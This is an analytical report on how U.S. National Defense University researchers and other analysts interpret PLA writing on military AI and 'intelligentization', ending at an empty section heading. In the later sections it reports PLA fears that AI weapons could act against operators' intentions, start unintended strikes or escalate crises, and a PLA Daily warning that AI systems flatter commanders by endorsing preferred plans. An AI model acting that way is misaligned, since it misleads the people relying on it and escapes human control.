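# The PLA and Military AI in the Work of the U.S. National Defense University's China Center

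## The center, its publications and the Chinese terms

The Center for the Study of Chinese Military Affairs is part of the U.S. National Defense University (NDU) in Washington, a school for senior officers and civilian officials. Its researchers study the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. PLA authors have argued for years that artificial intelligence will change the way armies fight, and they call the effort to prepare for that change "intelligentization". Foreign analysts disagree about what the word covers and how far the writing reflects policy. The center's staff have dealt with the subject mostly within studies of strategy and command. Longer treatments in NDU's journals often come from people who do not work there, so a claim published under the university's name may come from an outside author, such as a Japanese colonel.

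### The center and its staff

The center is part of the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), NDU's research arm, which dates from 1984. INSS runs five programs, on critical threats, the defense industrial base, future warfare, homeland defense and military alliances. It also houses a center on weapons of mass destruction and the university's publisher, NDU Press. Congress mandated the China center's mission, which INSS describes on its page about the center as being a "national focal point" for research on China's goals and strategic posture, and on China's ability to "develop, field, and deploy an effective military instrument".

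AI falls within that mission but is not central to it. INSS's *Research Topics* page lists AI under "disruptive technology", while its China heading covers military reform, nuclear modernization, space and cyber capabilities, and China's relations with its neighbors and the United States.

Phillip Saunders, the director, is a former Air Force officer who ran a program on East Asian nonproliferation in Monterey, California, from 1999 to 2003. Joel Wuthnow, a senior research fellow, works on Chinese military strategy and was previously a China analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses. Together they wrote *China's Quest for Military Supremacy* (2025). A third researcher, Elliot Ji, works in the fields closest to AI, which INSS lists as Chinese military technological innovation and the defense industry.

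No title on INSS's publication list for Saunders or its selected list for Wuthnow mentions AI or intelligentization. Saunders and Wuthnow discuss AI incidentally, in work on how the PLA plans, commands and trains. Their recent work has focused largely on the high command, with good reason. In January 2026 Beijing announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's top general, and INSS's *Publications* page for the following weeks lists many articles on Xi Jinping's purges.

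### Who wrote what

The center's staff publish their longest studies as monographs in China Strategic Perspectives, a series that Saunders edits. One is Wuthnow's *Taming the Hegemon* (2025), on Chinese thinking about how to counter U.S. intervention in Asia. Shorter papers go into INSS's Strategic Forum series, among them Wuthnow's 2022 paper on what the PLA might learn from the war in Ukraine. The staff also edit books with outside scholars, such as *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA* (2019), and write for journals that NDU does not control. *China's military strategy for a 'new era'*, an account of China's current strategy by Wuthnow and M. Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, appeared in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*.

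The China Strategic Perspectives series includes papers by writers who were not on the center's staff, such as Godwin and Miller's *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013).

Other parts of INSS have people who work on military AI full time. INSS's *Leadership and Staff* page lists Elise Annett as a fellow for AI, disruptive technology and future warfare, James Giordano as a senior fellow in much the same field, and T.X. Hammes as a specialist in future conflict and technology. In August and September 2026 alone, INSS's *Research and Commentary* page announced an article and a book chapter by Annett and Giordano on "SYNTHComm", their scheme for combining human judgment and AI in military command. This work is about command in general, so it is not evidence about the PLA. The same page does mention one direct comparison of Chinese and American approaches to AI in nuclear strategy, a paper by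 research intern Alex Richter that won a U.S. Strategic Command essay award.

NDU Press publishes *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal for the U.S. armed forces, and the university also has a security journal called *PRISM*. Both take articles from authors outside NDU. The most useful of these for this subject is by Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force who heads a defense policy section on the Japanese Joint Staff. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read a year of military theory articles in the PLA's own newspaper. His conclusions should not be attributed to the center. Wuthnow's should not be attributed to NDU either, because his articles carry a notice that the views are his own and do not represent the university, the Defense Department or the U.S. government.

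### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

The PLA divides its modernization into three stages. Mechanization moves a force from marching on foot to using trucks, armored vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization builds the force around networks, sensors and precision weapons. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the aims of informatization as better command and control, more precise strikes and the use of space, cyber and electromagnetic capabilities. Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. Intelligentization adds AI and related technologies.

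The stages overlap, and Xi called for all of them at once in his 2017 speech to the Communist Party's 19th Congress. According to CSET, he told the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization. The Chinese text of the speech contains the term "intelligentization", though the official English version obscures it by using the phrase "intelligent military". Takagi is therefore mistaken when he writes that the concept did not come up at that congress.

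Because the stages overlap, the PLA may still be working on the earlier ones when a Chinese author announces the age of intelligentization. A brigade can receive drones with AI on board while its radios still fail to connect it to the air force. The most recent edition of a leading PLA textbook, which Wuthnow reviewed in 2021, refers to the "intelligentized features" of informatized wars, which places the third stage inside the second.

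### What counts as intelligentization

The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese government has published no official definition of "intelligentized warfare", the form of war that PLA writers expect once AI and autonomous systems shape the fighting. Several Chinese researchers describe it as integrated warfare on land and sea, in air and space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive arenas, using "intelligent weaponry and equipment" and the methods that go with them. This description does not explain "intelligent", so foreign analysts have had to define the term themselves.

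Wuthnow uses the term "intelligentization" broadly. His 2021 article in China Brief, *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, treats it as a new phase of modernization in which advanced technologies reach the battlefield, such as AI, robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, hypersonics, unmanned autonomous systems and big data analysis. Takagi opens his article with a much narrower meaning, the use of weapons systems based on AI. CSET's usage falls between the two, covering "artificial intelligence (AI) and other advanced technologies" for defense.

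The PLA could equip a missile brigade with a new hypersonic weapon, one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound, that uses conventional guidance and no machine learning. This would be a step in intelligentization under Wuthnow's definition but not under Takagi's. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about the brigade and still disagree about whether China had made progress.

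Takagi does not keep to the narrow definition. When he counts articles, he equates intelligentization with "the military use of AI", and he goes on to discuss staff planning, training schedules and supply forecasts, none of which is a weapon. He is right to include them, since software that helps a headquarters draft a plan could matter more than a smarter missile, but doing so broadens the term.

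Wuthnow's version is too loose to serve as a measure of AI, because almost any modern weapon would meet it. It is still a fair warning that a Chinese official who praises "intelligentized equipment" may not have an algorithm in mind. For each claim, it is safer to ask which technology the author means and what it does, though the answers won't show whether the technologies work together. In the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) identify integration as the key to the PLA's intelligentization goals, and counting new equipment does not measure it.

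### Which Chinese sources carry weight

The evidence is mostly text, and Chinese texts differ greatly in authority. Analysts generally follow a rule from Alice Miller, a longtime student of Chinese official media, that the weight of a comment depends on where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) turned this rule into a visual guide. An editorial in *People's Daily* ranks high because it represents the newspaper, and the newspaper represents the party's Central Committee. In their monograph, Godwin and Miller apply the same logic to crises. They describe how Beijing escalates through a graded series of official protests, authoritative press comment and leaders' statements, so that a reader who knows the grades can tell a routine complaint from a threat.

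Party and state documents and senior leaders' speeches are the most authoritative sources, but they can be short on detail. Wuthnow's *Deciphering China's Intentions* (Asan Forum, 2019) gives the example of the party's goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century, which could mean the latest weapons, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, or the reach to operate around the globe. The documents don't specify which, and Wuthnow allows that senior party officials may not know either. Such texts also serve other purposes, such as praising the leader or reassuring nationalists at home. The most important of these documents for the PLA are the military strategic guidelines, which the Central Military Commission, the party body under Xi that commands the armed forces, does not publish in full.

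The best-known teaching text is *Science of Military Strategy*, which the PLA's own National Defense University (China's NDU) revised in 2020 for courses that train officers of senior colonel rank and above. Wuthnow says the book is not doctrine, but he thinks its authors had probably seen classified or other non-public material, including the guidelines. A drafting team under a lieutenant general coordinated the chapters. Changes between editions are therefore decent evidence of what the PLA's educators want commanders to learn, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA has bought or can do.

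The authority of *PLA Daily* is harder to judge. Takagi calls it authoritative, and it is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Under Miller's rule, however, an essay signed by two people does not have the same standing as an editorial published in the newspaper's name. The paper typically runs four articles on military theory every Tuesday and Thursday, and ran about 370 in 2023, so an analyst can find a quotation to support nearly any view of future war. In January 2025, it published Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match people across most kinds of thinking. The essay's publication shows that two authors could discuss the idea in the military's main newspaper, but not that anyone on the Central Military Commission has adopted it.

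Academics, think tank experts and the retired or serving officers who appear on television rank below the official voices. Wuthnow places a "quasi-authoritative" class between the two, a category he borrows from the China scholar Michael Swaine. It includes *People's Daily* commentaries published under punning pen names such as "Zhong Sheng", which looks like a person's name but sounds like "voice of China". Wuthnow cautions that a provocative remark by a uniformed officer in a state television debate does not mean that escalation is coming, and that outsiders often struggle to tell well-informed experts from merely prolific ones.

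He makes a good case for keeping this material. After U.S. aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Chinese policy circles openly debated how threatening the United States was, and the debate ended in a key strategic judgment by the leadership. Anyone who ignored the experts would have missed it. An officer's article on AI can similarly be a clue about a question the party has yet to settle. To treat it as policy, an analyst needs supporting evidence, such as a leader's speech, a procurement notice or a change in training.

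### An earlier debate about future war

*China Debates the Future Security Environment*, published by NDU Press in 2000, centers on the same problem. In it, Michael Pillsbury sorted 55 Chinese military authors into three schools. The People's War school, loyal to Mao Zedong, prepared for a long defense against invasion, with millions of militia. The Local War school expected short, intense fights near China's borders. A third school wrote about a "revolution in military affairs" and wanted networked forces, long-range precision strikes and attacks on satellites. The Local War school produced more than 40 books on the lessons of the 1991 Gulf War and several hundred articles in the same military newspaper that Takagi would later read. Many foreign scholars had concluded that Local War was official doctrine, but PLA officers denied that any such doctrine existed when Pillsbury and Dennis Blasko,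 a former U.S. Army attaché in Beijing, asked them in the mid-1990s. The revolution school produced only a few books and perhaps a few dozen articles, but much of what it asked for later became PLA policy as informatization.

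## Whether China's official strategy calls for intelligentized warfare

In official documents, China directs the PLA to develop AI and related technologies and describes intelligentized war as something that is coming. But in 2022, Wuthnow and Fravel found no official confirmation that this is the war the PLA must plan for.

### The 2019 white paper

In July 2019, China's State Council Information Office published a defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. The English edition describes war as "evolving in form towards informationized warfare" (the translators' word for "informatized") and adds that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese text is slightly stronger. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, translates the last clause to mean that there are indications of intelligentized warfare emerging.

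Dahm, a retired U.S. Navy intelligence officer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also thinks the first clause describes an evolution within informatized war, not a movement toward it. The Chinese grammar favors the official translation, and the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* translates the clause the same way. If the official translation is right, Beijing thought in 2019 that even informatized war had not fully arrived.

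The line comes from a passage on global military competition, so it is a forecast about armies in general. AI heads a list of technologies whose military use is spreading, followed by quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things. The sentence about weapons was not new, because the 2015 white paper had already described a trend toward long-range, "intelligent", stealthy and unmanned equipment, as the Jamestown Foundation points out.

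The government wrote that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization" and is "in urgent need ...". It warned of technological surprise and a "growing technological generation gap", and conceded that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". A government may publish such admissions for reasons such as calming its neighbors or defending its military budget. The admission about mechanization is still believable, because the official deadline for that stage was a year away.

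The white paper set goals of generally achieving mechanization by 2020, basically completing military modernization by 2035, and having "world-class forces" by mid-century. The later two dates come from Xi's speech at the 2017 Party Congress, which the RAND report *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts* summarizes in similar terms. The government also called for faster development of an "intelligent military", which is an instruction about what kind of force to build. The passage on the new military strategic guideline covers active defense and the promise not to attack first, but it contains no phrase for the kind of war the PLA should expect to fight, although earlier guidelines had one.

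### How a guideline changes

Fravel wrote in China Brief's *China's New Military Strategy* (2015) that a strategic guideline sets out how China plans to wage its next war. It identifies an opponent and a "main strategic direction", the place where conflict is most likely and where resources should go first. It also sets the "basis of preparations for military struggle", the kind of war to prepare for, and the "basic guiding thought", a short statement of how to fight it. The Central Military Commission adopts a new guideline when it concludes that one or more of these have changed.

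Fravel counts the guidelines of 1956, 1980 and 1993 as major changes and the others as adjustments. The 1993 version followed the Gulf War, which persuaded Chinese leaders that how wars were fought had changed fundamentally. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, told the PLA to prepare for local wars under "modern especially high-technology conditions". In 2004 he replaced those words with "under the conditions of informationization". A decade later the commission dropped four Chinese characters, and the goal became "winning informationized local wars". A researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science said the deletion marked "a qualitative change", because information now dominated war and was no longer merely one of its conditions.

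Because the guidelines are largely secret, a change of four characters in an official document may be the only public sign that the commission has revised its view of war.

### The case for continuity

In January 2019 Xi told the PLA to carry out a "military strategic guideline for the new era". The Pentagon concluded from that speech that China had changed its national military strategy. Wuthnow and Fravel found two Chinese sources that supported this conclusion: a senior officer in the commission's Joint Staff Department, who discussed the new guideline on the day the white paper came out, and an article in the journal *China Military Science*.

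None of these sources explained what had changed. Wuthnow and Fravel therefore checked whether the Chinese terms for six components of a guideline had changed after January 2019. They gave most weight to white papers, party documents and statements by defense spokespersons, and less to publications by PLA institutes whose experts probably know what the guidelines contain. They found a new name but none of the new terminology that would accompany a major change. They called the 2019 strategy largely "a rebranding or relabeling" of the one adopted in 2014. All nine earlier strategies since 1949 had made at least minor substantive changes, so the 2019 strategy may be an exception.

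Wuthnow and Fravel argue that the strategy got its new name because Xi, whose slogan is "new era", had consolidated his power, Beijing saw growing threats from the United States and Taiwan, and the PLA had just reorganized its command structure. They conclude that the leadership wanted the PLA to concentrate on "the necessary and the achievable". That priority fits the PLA's condition at the time, since it had not finished mechanizing.

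The method can detect only changes in public wording. If the commission rewrote its secret planning assumptions but kept the old phrases, the comparison would not show the change. Wuthnow and Fravel call one of their judgments tentative because it depends on a phrase that was missing from the 2019 white paper but still in use in *PLA Daily*.

Wuthnow and Fravel do not think the strategy is fixed. They name three developments that could bring a larger change: a shift in the strategic landscape, rapid modernization, and new operational concepts. The first could occur if the U.S.-China rivalry kept escalating after a failed Chinese invasion of Taiwan. AI could matter to the other two. The PLA might field AI-enabled forces faster than its leaders expected, or its theorists might develop a way to use them that the Central Military Commission accepts as the basis for planning.

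### The test for a new strategy

Wuthnow and Fravel argue that a real shift in strategy would require official confirmation of a new formula for the "basis of preparations". The 2015 white paper gave such confirmation when it stated explicitly that the basis would now be "winning informationized local wars".

Newspaper vocabulary can give an earlier hint of a change. In his July 2015 China Brief article, Fravel found that the phrase had appeared 50 times in *PLA Daily*, 38 of them since mid-August 2014. The 2004 formula had appeared only 13 times in the same months, and never in connection with an official decision. The white paper had already confirmed the change, so Fravel used this pattern only to estimate that the commission had made it in the summer of 2014.

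In a similar count, Wuthnow and Fravel found that a newer expression for future war appeared 13 times in *PLA Daily* in 2021, including once in a feature of 100 questions on party affairs in the military. The words "to win" often preceded it, as they had in earlier guidelines. That made it look like a candidate to replace "informatized local wars", but no authoritative source confirmed that it had. The count was also low, since the 2014 formula had appeared almost three times as often in less than a year.

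The test is strict, and official confirmation can lag a new strategy by months or years. The commission adopted the 2004 guideline in June of that year, and the first public reference came in a white paper six months later. Beijing took several more years to confirm that "integrated joint operations" had become the PLA's basic form of operations under that guideline. Jiang's 1993 speech did not appear openly until 2006. The lack of confirmation in 2021 is therefore a good reason not to claim that China had a new strategy, but it is weaker evidence that the commission was not preparing one.

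### The dispute over the 2020 textbook

The other main evidence is *Science of Military Strategy*, the textbook that China's NDU revised in August 2020. In his 2021 review for China Brief, Wuthnow compared it with the 2017 edition. The drafters wrote in a postscript that they wanted to adapt the book to a "major trend", the shift from informatized to intelligentized warfare. The adoption of the new guideline was another reason for the revision.

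The revised edition expands the 2017 edition's references to intelligentization in several places. The chapter on war planning has a new section on the characteristics of informatized local wars, which describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization". Most chapters on individual services now include intelligentization among the capabilities to develop. The change is clearest in the navy chapter, where the section on modernizing equipment dealt with mechanized and informatized systems in 2017 and now calls for progress in research and development on "intelligentized equipment". A new chapter on joint logistics covers unmanned and intelligentized support.

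The book's structure barely changed. It grew from 442 pages to 452, and logistics was the only subject to gain a chapter. Several other additions had little to do with AI, such as new sections on political work in wartime, strategic reconnaissance and naval operations far from home. Wuthnow concluded that the book is "not a fundamental rethinking of China's military strategy".

In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) reads the same edition as "a decisive doctrinal turn". Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration at Edgewood College who works on security and military innovation, argues that the book makes intelligentized warfare "the dominant paradigm of future conflict". In Mayer's view, China's NDU has placed AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations at the center of Chinese strategy. Mayer does not expect this to give China a decisive edge immediately, and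 calls it a "doctrinal bet" that Beijing can close the gap by taking more risks.

The postscript is the best evidence for Mayer's view, since the drafters named intelligentization as the direction in which war is moving. The chapter on war planning supports that view less well, because it treats intelligentization as a feature of "informationized local wars", the category set by the 2014 guideline. If intelligentized war had become the dominant paradigm, the planning chapter would probably be about that kind of war. Mayer cites the textbook in support of this view without giving a chapter or page. Mayer also links to Wuthnow and Fravel's study for a point about centralized decision-making, but does not address their finding of continuity.

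The word "codify" is also a problem because Wuthnow describes the book as teaching material, and professors at China's NDU cannot set doctrine for the PLA. That authority belongs to the Central Military Commission, which issued a new outline for joint operations in November 2020. Based on the published text, Wuthnow has the much stronger argument.

One passage suggests more than a relabeling, though AI is not its main subject. According to the chapter on operational guidance, the basic form of operations has changed from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations", which means close coordination across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the cognitive domain. Wuthnow and Fravel note that the book also adds "multi-domain and integrated" to the basic guiding thought. Both phrases describe matters that the guidelines cover, so the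 textbook may reflect a substantive change that no white paper has announced. Even then, the change would be in how the services fight together, and the strategy would still be to prepare for an informatized war.

### Official wording since 2019

The party gave intelligentization a firmer place in its plans in November 2020, when the Central Committee's proposal for the 2021–2025 five-year plan called for faster "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Wuthnow and Fravel treat this as part of a new goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary. That goal appears to have replaced the 2020 goal as the first step toward the targets for 2035 and mid-century.

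Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, a newsletter article on the proposal, compares the addition to the adoption of informatization in the 1990s. The "guidelines" in its title are goals for building the force, not the military strategic guidelines. Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, explained the formula in *People's Daily*, writing that mechanization is the base, informatization leads, and intelligentization sets the direction. Xu's rank gives his article far more authority than a textbook, but he too was writing about modernization.

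On the day Xu's article appeared, the Defense Ministry announced that the PLA had "basically" achieved mechanization, just before the deadline for doing so. Only 16 months earlier, according to the white paper, the task was still unfinished. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Wu Zhizhong of the Academy of Military Sciences had written that the PLA's mechanization and informatization were "not sufficient" and that its intelligent development had "just started". The announcement shows that the party considered the target met, but it is poor evidence of how well equipped the average brigade was.

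At least one article in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* goes further and discusses how to win wars that are both informatized and intelligentized. *People's Daily* republished the article, and Chinascope summarizes it in *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*.

Neither the 2020 proposal nor the article meets Wuthnow and Fravel's test, because the proposal sets a goal for building the force and a newspaper article cannot confirm a new basis for war preparations. A forecast has become strategy before. Dahm points out that the 2002 white paper described war as developing toward informatization, much as the 2019 edition described intelligentized war as approaching. Jiang wrote informatization into the guideline within about two years, in June 2004. Wuthnow and Fravel had found no equivalent step for intelligentization when they published their study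 in March 2022, more than two and a half years after the "on the horizon" line.

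## What PLA writers expect from AI and what worries them

China's leaders have ordered the PLA to develop AI, but their published documents contain little about what officers should do with it, so analysts turn to the articles that PLA authors write for newspapers and journals. Takagi, the Japanese army colonel from outside the center, wrote the main study of these articles in an NDU journal. It ran in the Commentary section of *Joint Force Quarterly*, Issue 116 (1st Quarter 2025).

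### A year of military theory in PLA Daily

Takagi read roughly 370 military theory articles from 2023, and 132 of them referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. He counted 40 articles on the use of AI in military decisionmaking, 27 on its use in unmanned weapons, 14 on its use in cognitive domain operations (attempts to change what people believe, feel and decide) and 10 on its use in situational awareness (knowing where each side's forces are and how the fight is changing).

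Those counts add up to 91. Takagi mentions other articles on training, logistics and weapons development, but he doesn't say how many there are or whether one article could fall under two headings. The figures are enough to show that command interested these authors most.

The theorists in *PLA Daily* wrote about decision-making four times as often as about sorting sensor data, perhaps because their readers are officers. This is a little surprising, because sorting sensor data is the easier job for a machine. Wang and colleagues, the RAND team, judge that existing AI is well suited to identifying and classifying targets. They think tactical decisions may require abilities that current models lack, such as a reliable internal picture of how the world works.

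Takagi chose 2023 because Xi had used the word "intelligentization" at the Party Congress the previous October. Takagi overlooked that Xi had already called for intelligentization at the 2017 Congress. By 2023, PLA authors had been debating AI for at least five years.

### From advising commanders to replacing them

Most PLA writers on decisionmaking want AI to make it faster. They expect AI to estimate whether a commander's plan will work, suggest changes to its riskier parts, and recommend new deployments as data arrive from each unit. Several caution that current AI can only help people draft, simulate and improve plans.

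Some PLA writers expect AI's role to grow in three phases. In the first, AI would improve human decisions. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would be trained on many historical battles, and a commander preparing for combat could ask it about similar wars. In the second, the commander would give guidance and the model would write the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or the whole operational plan. In the third, AI would run the process from planning through combat and dominate battlefield decisions.

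The optimists' evidence for the third phase comes from exams and board games. AI had outscored 90 percent of candidates on the U.S. bar exam and 99 percent in the USA Biology Olympiad, so they thought it had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. They also pointed to AlphaZero, a program that beat the Go champion AlphaGo after learning only from games against itself. They reasoned that an AI could similarly learn to predict future wars without studying wars humans have fought.

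Both arguments are weak. Exam questions have correct answers that the examiners already know. Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, while an enemy general hides his forces and may do something the simulation did not include. *PLA Daily* itself published another objection, that a model able to relearn within minutes or seconds, fast enough to keep up with a battle, would need so much computing power that only quantum computers could supply it.

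Other PLA authors divide decisions between people and machines by level of command. *Minds at War*, Kania's article in NDU's journal *PRISM* (volume 8, number 3), describes researchers who think automated decisions will eventually be necessary in tactical fighting. They would have commanders delegate some authority in campaigns and leave strategic decisions to humans. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), of the research organization CNA, found similar views in 52 Chinese articles from late 2017 to 2020. Most of the writers kept people in command, especially at the strategic level, while a minority expected machines to replace people completely because war would become too fast and complex.

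The military's newspaper has strongly favored the majority view. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, ran keyword searches on more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that increase reflects the growth in the newspaper's overall AI coverage, from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same period. The reasoning has stayed the same, that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war.

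Lim points out that *PLA Daily* publishes nothing without institutional approval, and takes the repetition as evidence of the institution's commitments, though not of officers' private views. The newspaper's editors also approved the articles predicting that AI will eventually dominate the battlefield, but a position repeated for eight years deserves more weight than a forecast a few authors made in 2023.

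### Swarms and autonomous weapons

In the 27 articles on unmanned weapons, PLA writers imagine robots that need no sleep, small aircraft that slip deep into enemy territory, and machines that watch China's long borders. One proposal is to use groups of autonomous craft to hold the deep sea and attack surface fleets from below, which might let a weaker navy challenge a stronger one.

Swarms appeal to some PLA writers because each machine can be simple. A single drone has limited combat power, but a network of drones with different functions could coordinate without a central controller, as birds do in a flock. These writers expect the swarm to develop a collective intelligence that no single drone has. Others are more cautious and prefer to mix crewed and uncrewed weapons so that each covers the other's weaknesses.

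Wang and colleagues found engineering work on this idea in journals from 2024 and 2025, where PLA researchers studied how drones in a swarm choose routes, hold formation and divide up targets. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that swarms would increasingly become the "main actors" in war. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that scientists from the same university were testing swarm control with real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200. A drone formation is much easier to manage in a test than when an enemy is jamming its radio links. The journals contain plenty of work on communication delays and interference, which suggests that the researchers know this.

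### Operations against the mind

Takagi describes cognitive domain operations step by step. The attacker collects data on a population, works out what will influence each group, and sends that group false stories and deepfakes. PLA writers compare information to ammunition and borrow openly from commercial advertising, which matches messages to a customer's browsing and shopping records. ChatGPT could help by analyzing public opinion and writing disinformation.

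Some of this writing may be warning about the United States rather than proposing what the PLA should do. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, translated an article on ChatGPT that Mao Weihao, a teacher at the PLA's Army Command College, published in *PLA Daily* on April 13, 2023. Mao discussed using the software to analyze public sentiment, as the articles in Takagi's survey do, but ChinaTalk reads him as implying that the United States will use its lead in language models against others. Describing a foreign threat in that much detail also gives the PLA ideas, but Takagi's count of 14 does not separate proposals from warnings, so it cannot show how many authors wanted the PLA to do these things.

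Kania's article in *PRISM* examines PLA thinking about cognition, including ways to alter the brain itself. When it was published, she was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and she wrote in her own name. She explains that PLA strategists expect war to become so fast and complicated that commanders will struggle to keep up. One answer is to hand decisions to machines. Another is to improve the commander with drugs, magnetic stimulation of the brain or a direct link to a computer. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, called "human-machine hybrid intelligence" the highest form of future intelligence.

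The term "mental dominance" recurs in this literature. It means the upper hand in a contest over how people think and decide, and it covers attacking an enemy's cognition as well as protecting and enhancing one's own. He Fuchu, a major general and geneticist who became vice president of the Academy of Military Science, predicted that "the human brain will become a new combat space".

Some of this has laboratory work behind it. A team at the National University of Defense Technology had spent more than 20 years on brain-machine interfaces, and its system used electrical signals from the brain to operate a robot, a vehicle or a computer. Military medical researchers were putting implants into macaques. At Zhejiang University, scientists connected a person's brain to electrodes in a live rat and had the person steer it through a maze. These experiments fall far short of the "brain networking"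 that Wu Haitao, a military medical researcher, hoped would link commanders with their units. Wu conceded that the technology was "far from mature" but called its triumph over existing systems inevitable, a claim that Kania's examples don't support.

Kania's material on biology is the most alarming and the hardest to weigh. China's NDU added a section on biological struggle to the 2017 edition of its strategy textbook, which carries some authority. The section refers to "specific ethnic genetic attacks", and Kania found the same possibility in other PLA writings. A 2016 dissertation by a student at the Academy of Military Medical Science, which carries very little authority, named CRISPR gene editing as one of three main technologies for making soldiers more effective. Kania calls the passages on genetic attack ambiguous and thinks that using gene editing to enhance soldiers is still a distant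 prospect. The stronger evidence in her article is that Liu's commission was funding programs on military brain science and human enhancement, which suggests that it took at least part of the idea seriously.

### Bad data, lost control and escalation

The most concrete worries of the PLA writers in Takagi's sample are about data. Machine learning usually needs large numbers of labeled examples, such as photographs in which someone has already marked the tanks, but reconnaissance images and intercepted messages arrive without labels. The enemy also uses camouflage and decoys to mix false information with true, and combat itself produces strange readings. An algorithm trained on this data may learn the wrong patterns. Several writers conclude that success in civilian fields such as speech recognition and self-driving cars will not carry over easily to war.

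PLA writers doubted ChatGPT because it predicts the next word, cannot recognize its own errors, and gives close to random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. They also worried that an adversary could contaminate that data.

Takagi reports a second group of fears, that weapons could act against their operators' intentions. A machine with no ethics or understanding of the laws of war might kill innocent people indiscriminately, so some authors want to keep a human in the loop. Unmanned weapons could also start a war with a first strike that no leader intended, or operations could move faster than politicians can decide, causing a crisis to escalate out of control.

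More recent articles in the same newspaper describe a subtler danger. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that in June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned that AI systems tend to tell users what they want to hear, even when the user is plainly wrong. At a headquarters, such a system could endorse the plan that a commander already prefers and leave out the alternatives. *PLA Daily*'s *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, a November 2026 article on uncertainty in command, similarly warns that although AI has made the battlefield more transparent, uncertainty survives in less visible form at every link in the chain of command. These problems would arise even in the first of the three phases, when AI only advises.

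### Takagi's argument that the PLA is betting on AI

Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and knows that it may be overestimating the technology. He thinks the PLA is going ahead because its theorists expect AI to create new forms of war. They argue that a large enough model with enough data may suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, as ChatGPT seemed to do. They also argue that AI could make many of the problems of conventional war irrelevant, as the car did with the manure from London's 300,000 horses, which looked like an insoluble problem early in the twentieth century. Takagi thinks the PLA's vision is summed up by the slogan that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them.

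The horse story is a weak reply to the worries about data. AI depends on data in a way that cars never depended on manure, and an enemy has every reason to keep spoiling that data.

Takagi offers two historical analogies of his own, which point in opposite directions. In the 1920s, the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers argued that bombers could win a war alone by terrorizing civilians. Takagi writes that no country surrendered in World War II because of strategic bombing alone, and that defenders developed radar and antiaircraft guns. In the second analogy, Germany began working out its theory of armored warfare while tanks were still primitive. In 1940 it quickly defeated France, which had more and better tanks but treated them as support for infantry. Takagi admits that nobody knows whether an AI-enabled PLA could achieve a similar surprise.

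Douhet's followers trusted a machine to win by itself, while the Germans found a better way to organize forces around one. PLA writers who expect AI to dominate battlefield decisions are closer to Douhet. Those who want crewed and uncrewed weapons to work together are closer to the Germans, although they have yet to prove that their methods work.

Takagi's claim that the PLA is aware of the risks is harder to support. He gives a count of the articles on AI's uses but not of those on its dangers. In his section on unmanned weapons, he writes that "some articles" discuss loss of control, but he describes the advice of only one. He later attributes a long list of risks to "many" articles, with a single endnote, and in his conclusion he writes that the PLA "extensively discusses" the risks. His sample also comes from one newspaper in one year, 2023. Lim's search covers more than eight years and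 shows that at least the insistence on human command was not unique to 2023, but it draws on the same newspaper.

A newspaper can print one author's praise of swarms and another's warning about bad data without any decisionmaker having weighed the two views against each other. One informed person weighing both would be better evidence. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a January 2025 essay by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, comes close. Both worked at China's NDU, and Hu, who had held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They expected human-level AI to transform war, doubted that people could control it, and urged readers to embrace it boldly while remaining cautious. An editor's afterword cited the rule that people overestimate a technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. The essay's attitude is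 much like the one Takagi describes, though neither man's post shows that he decided what the PLA would buy.

### Whether RAND's later sample agrees

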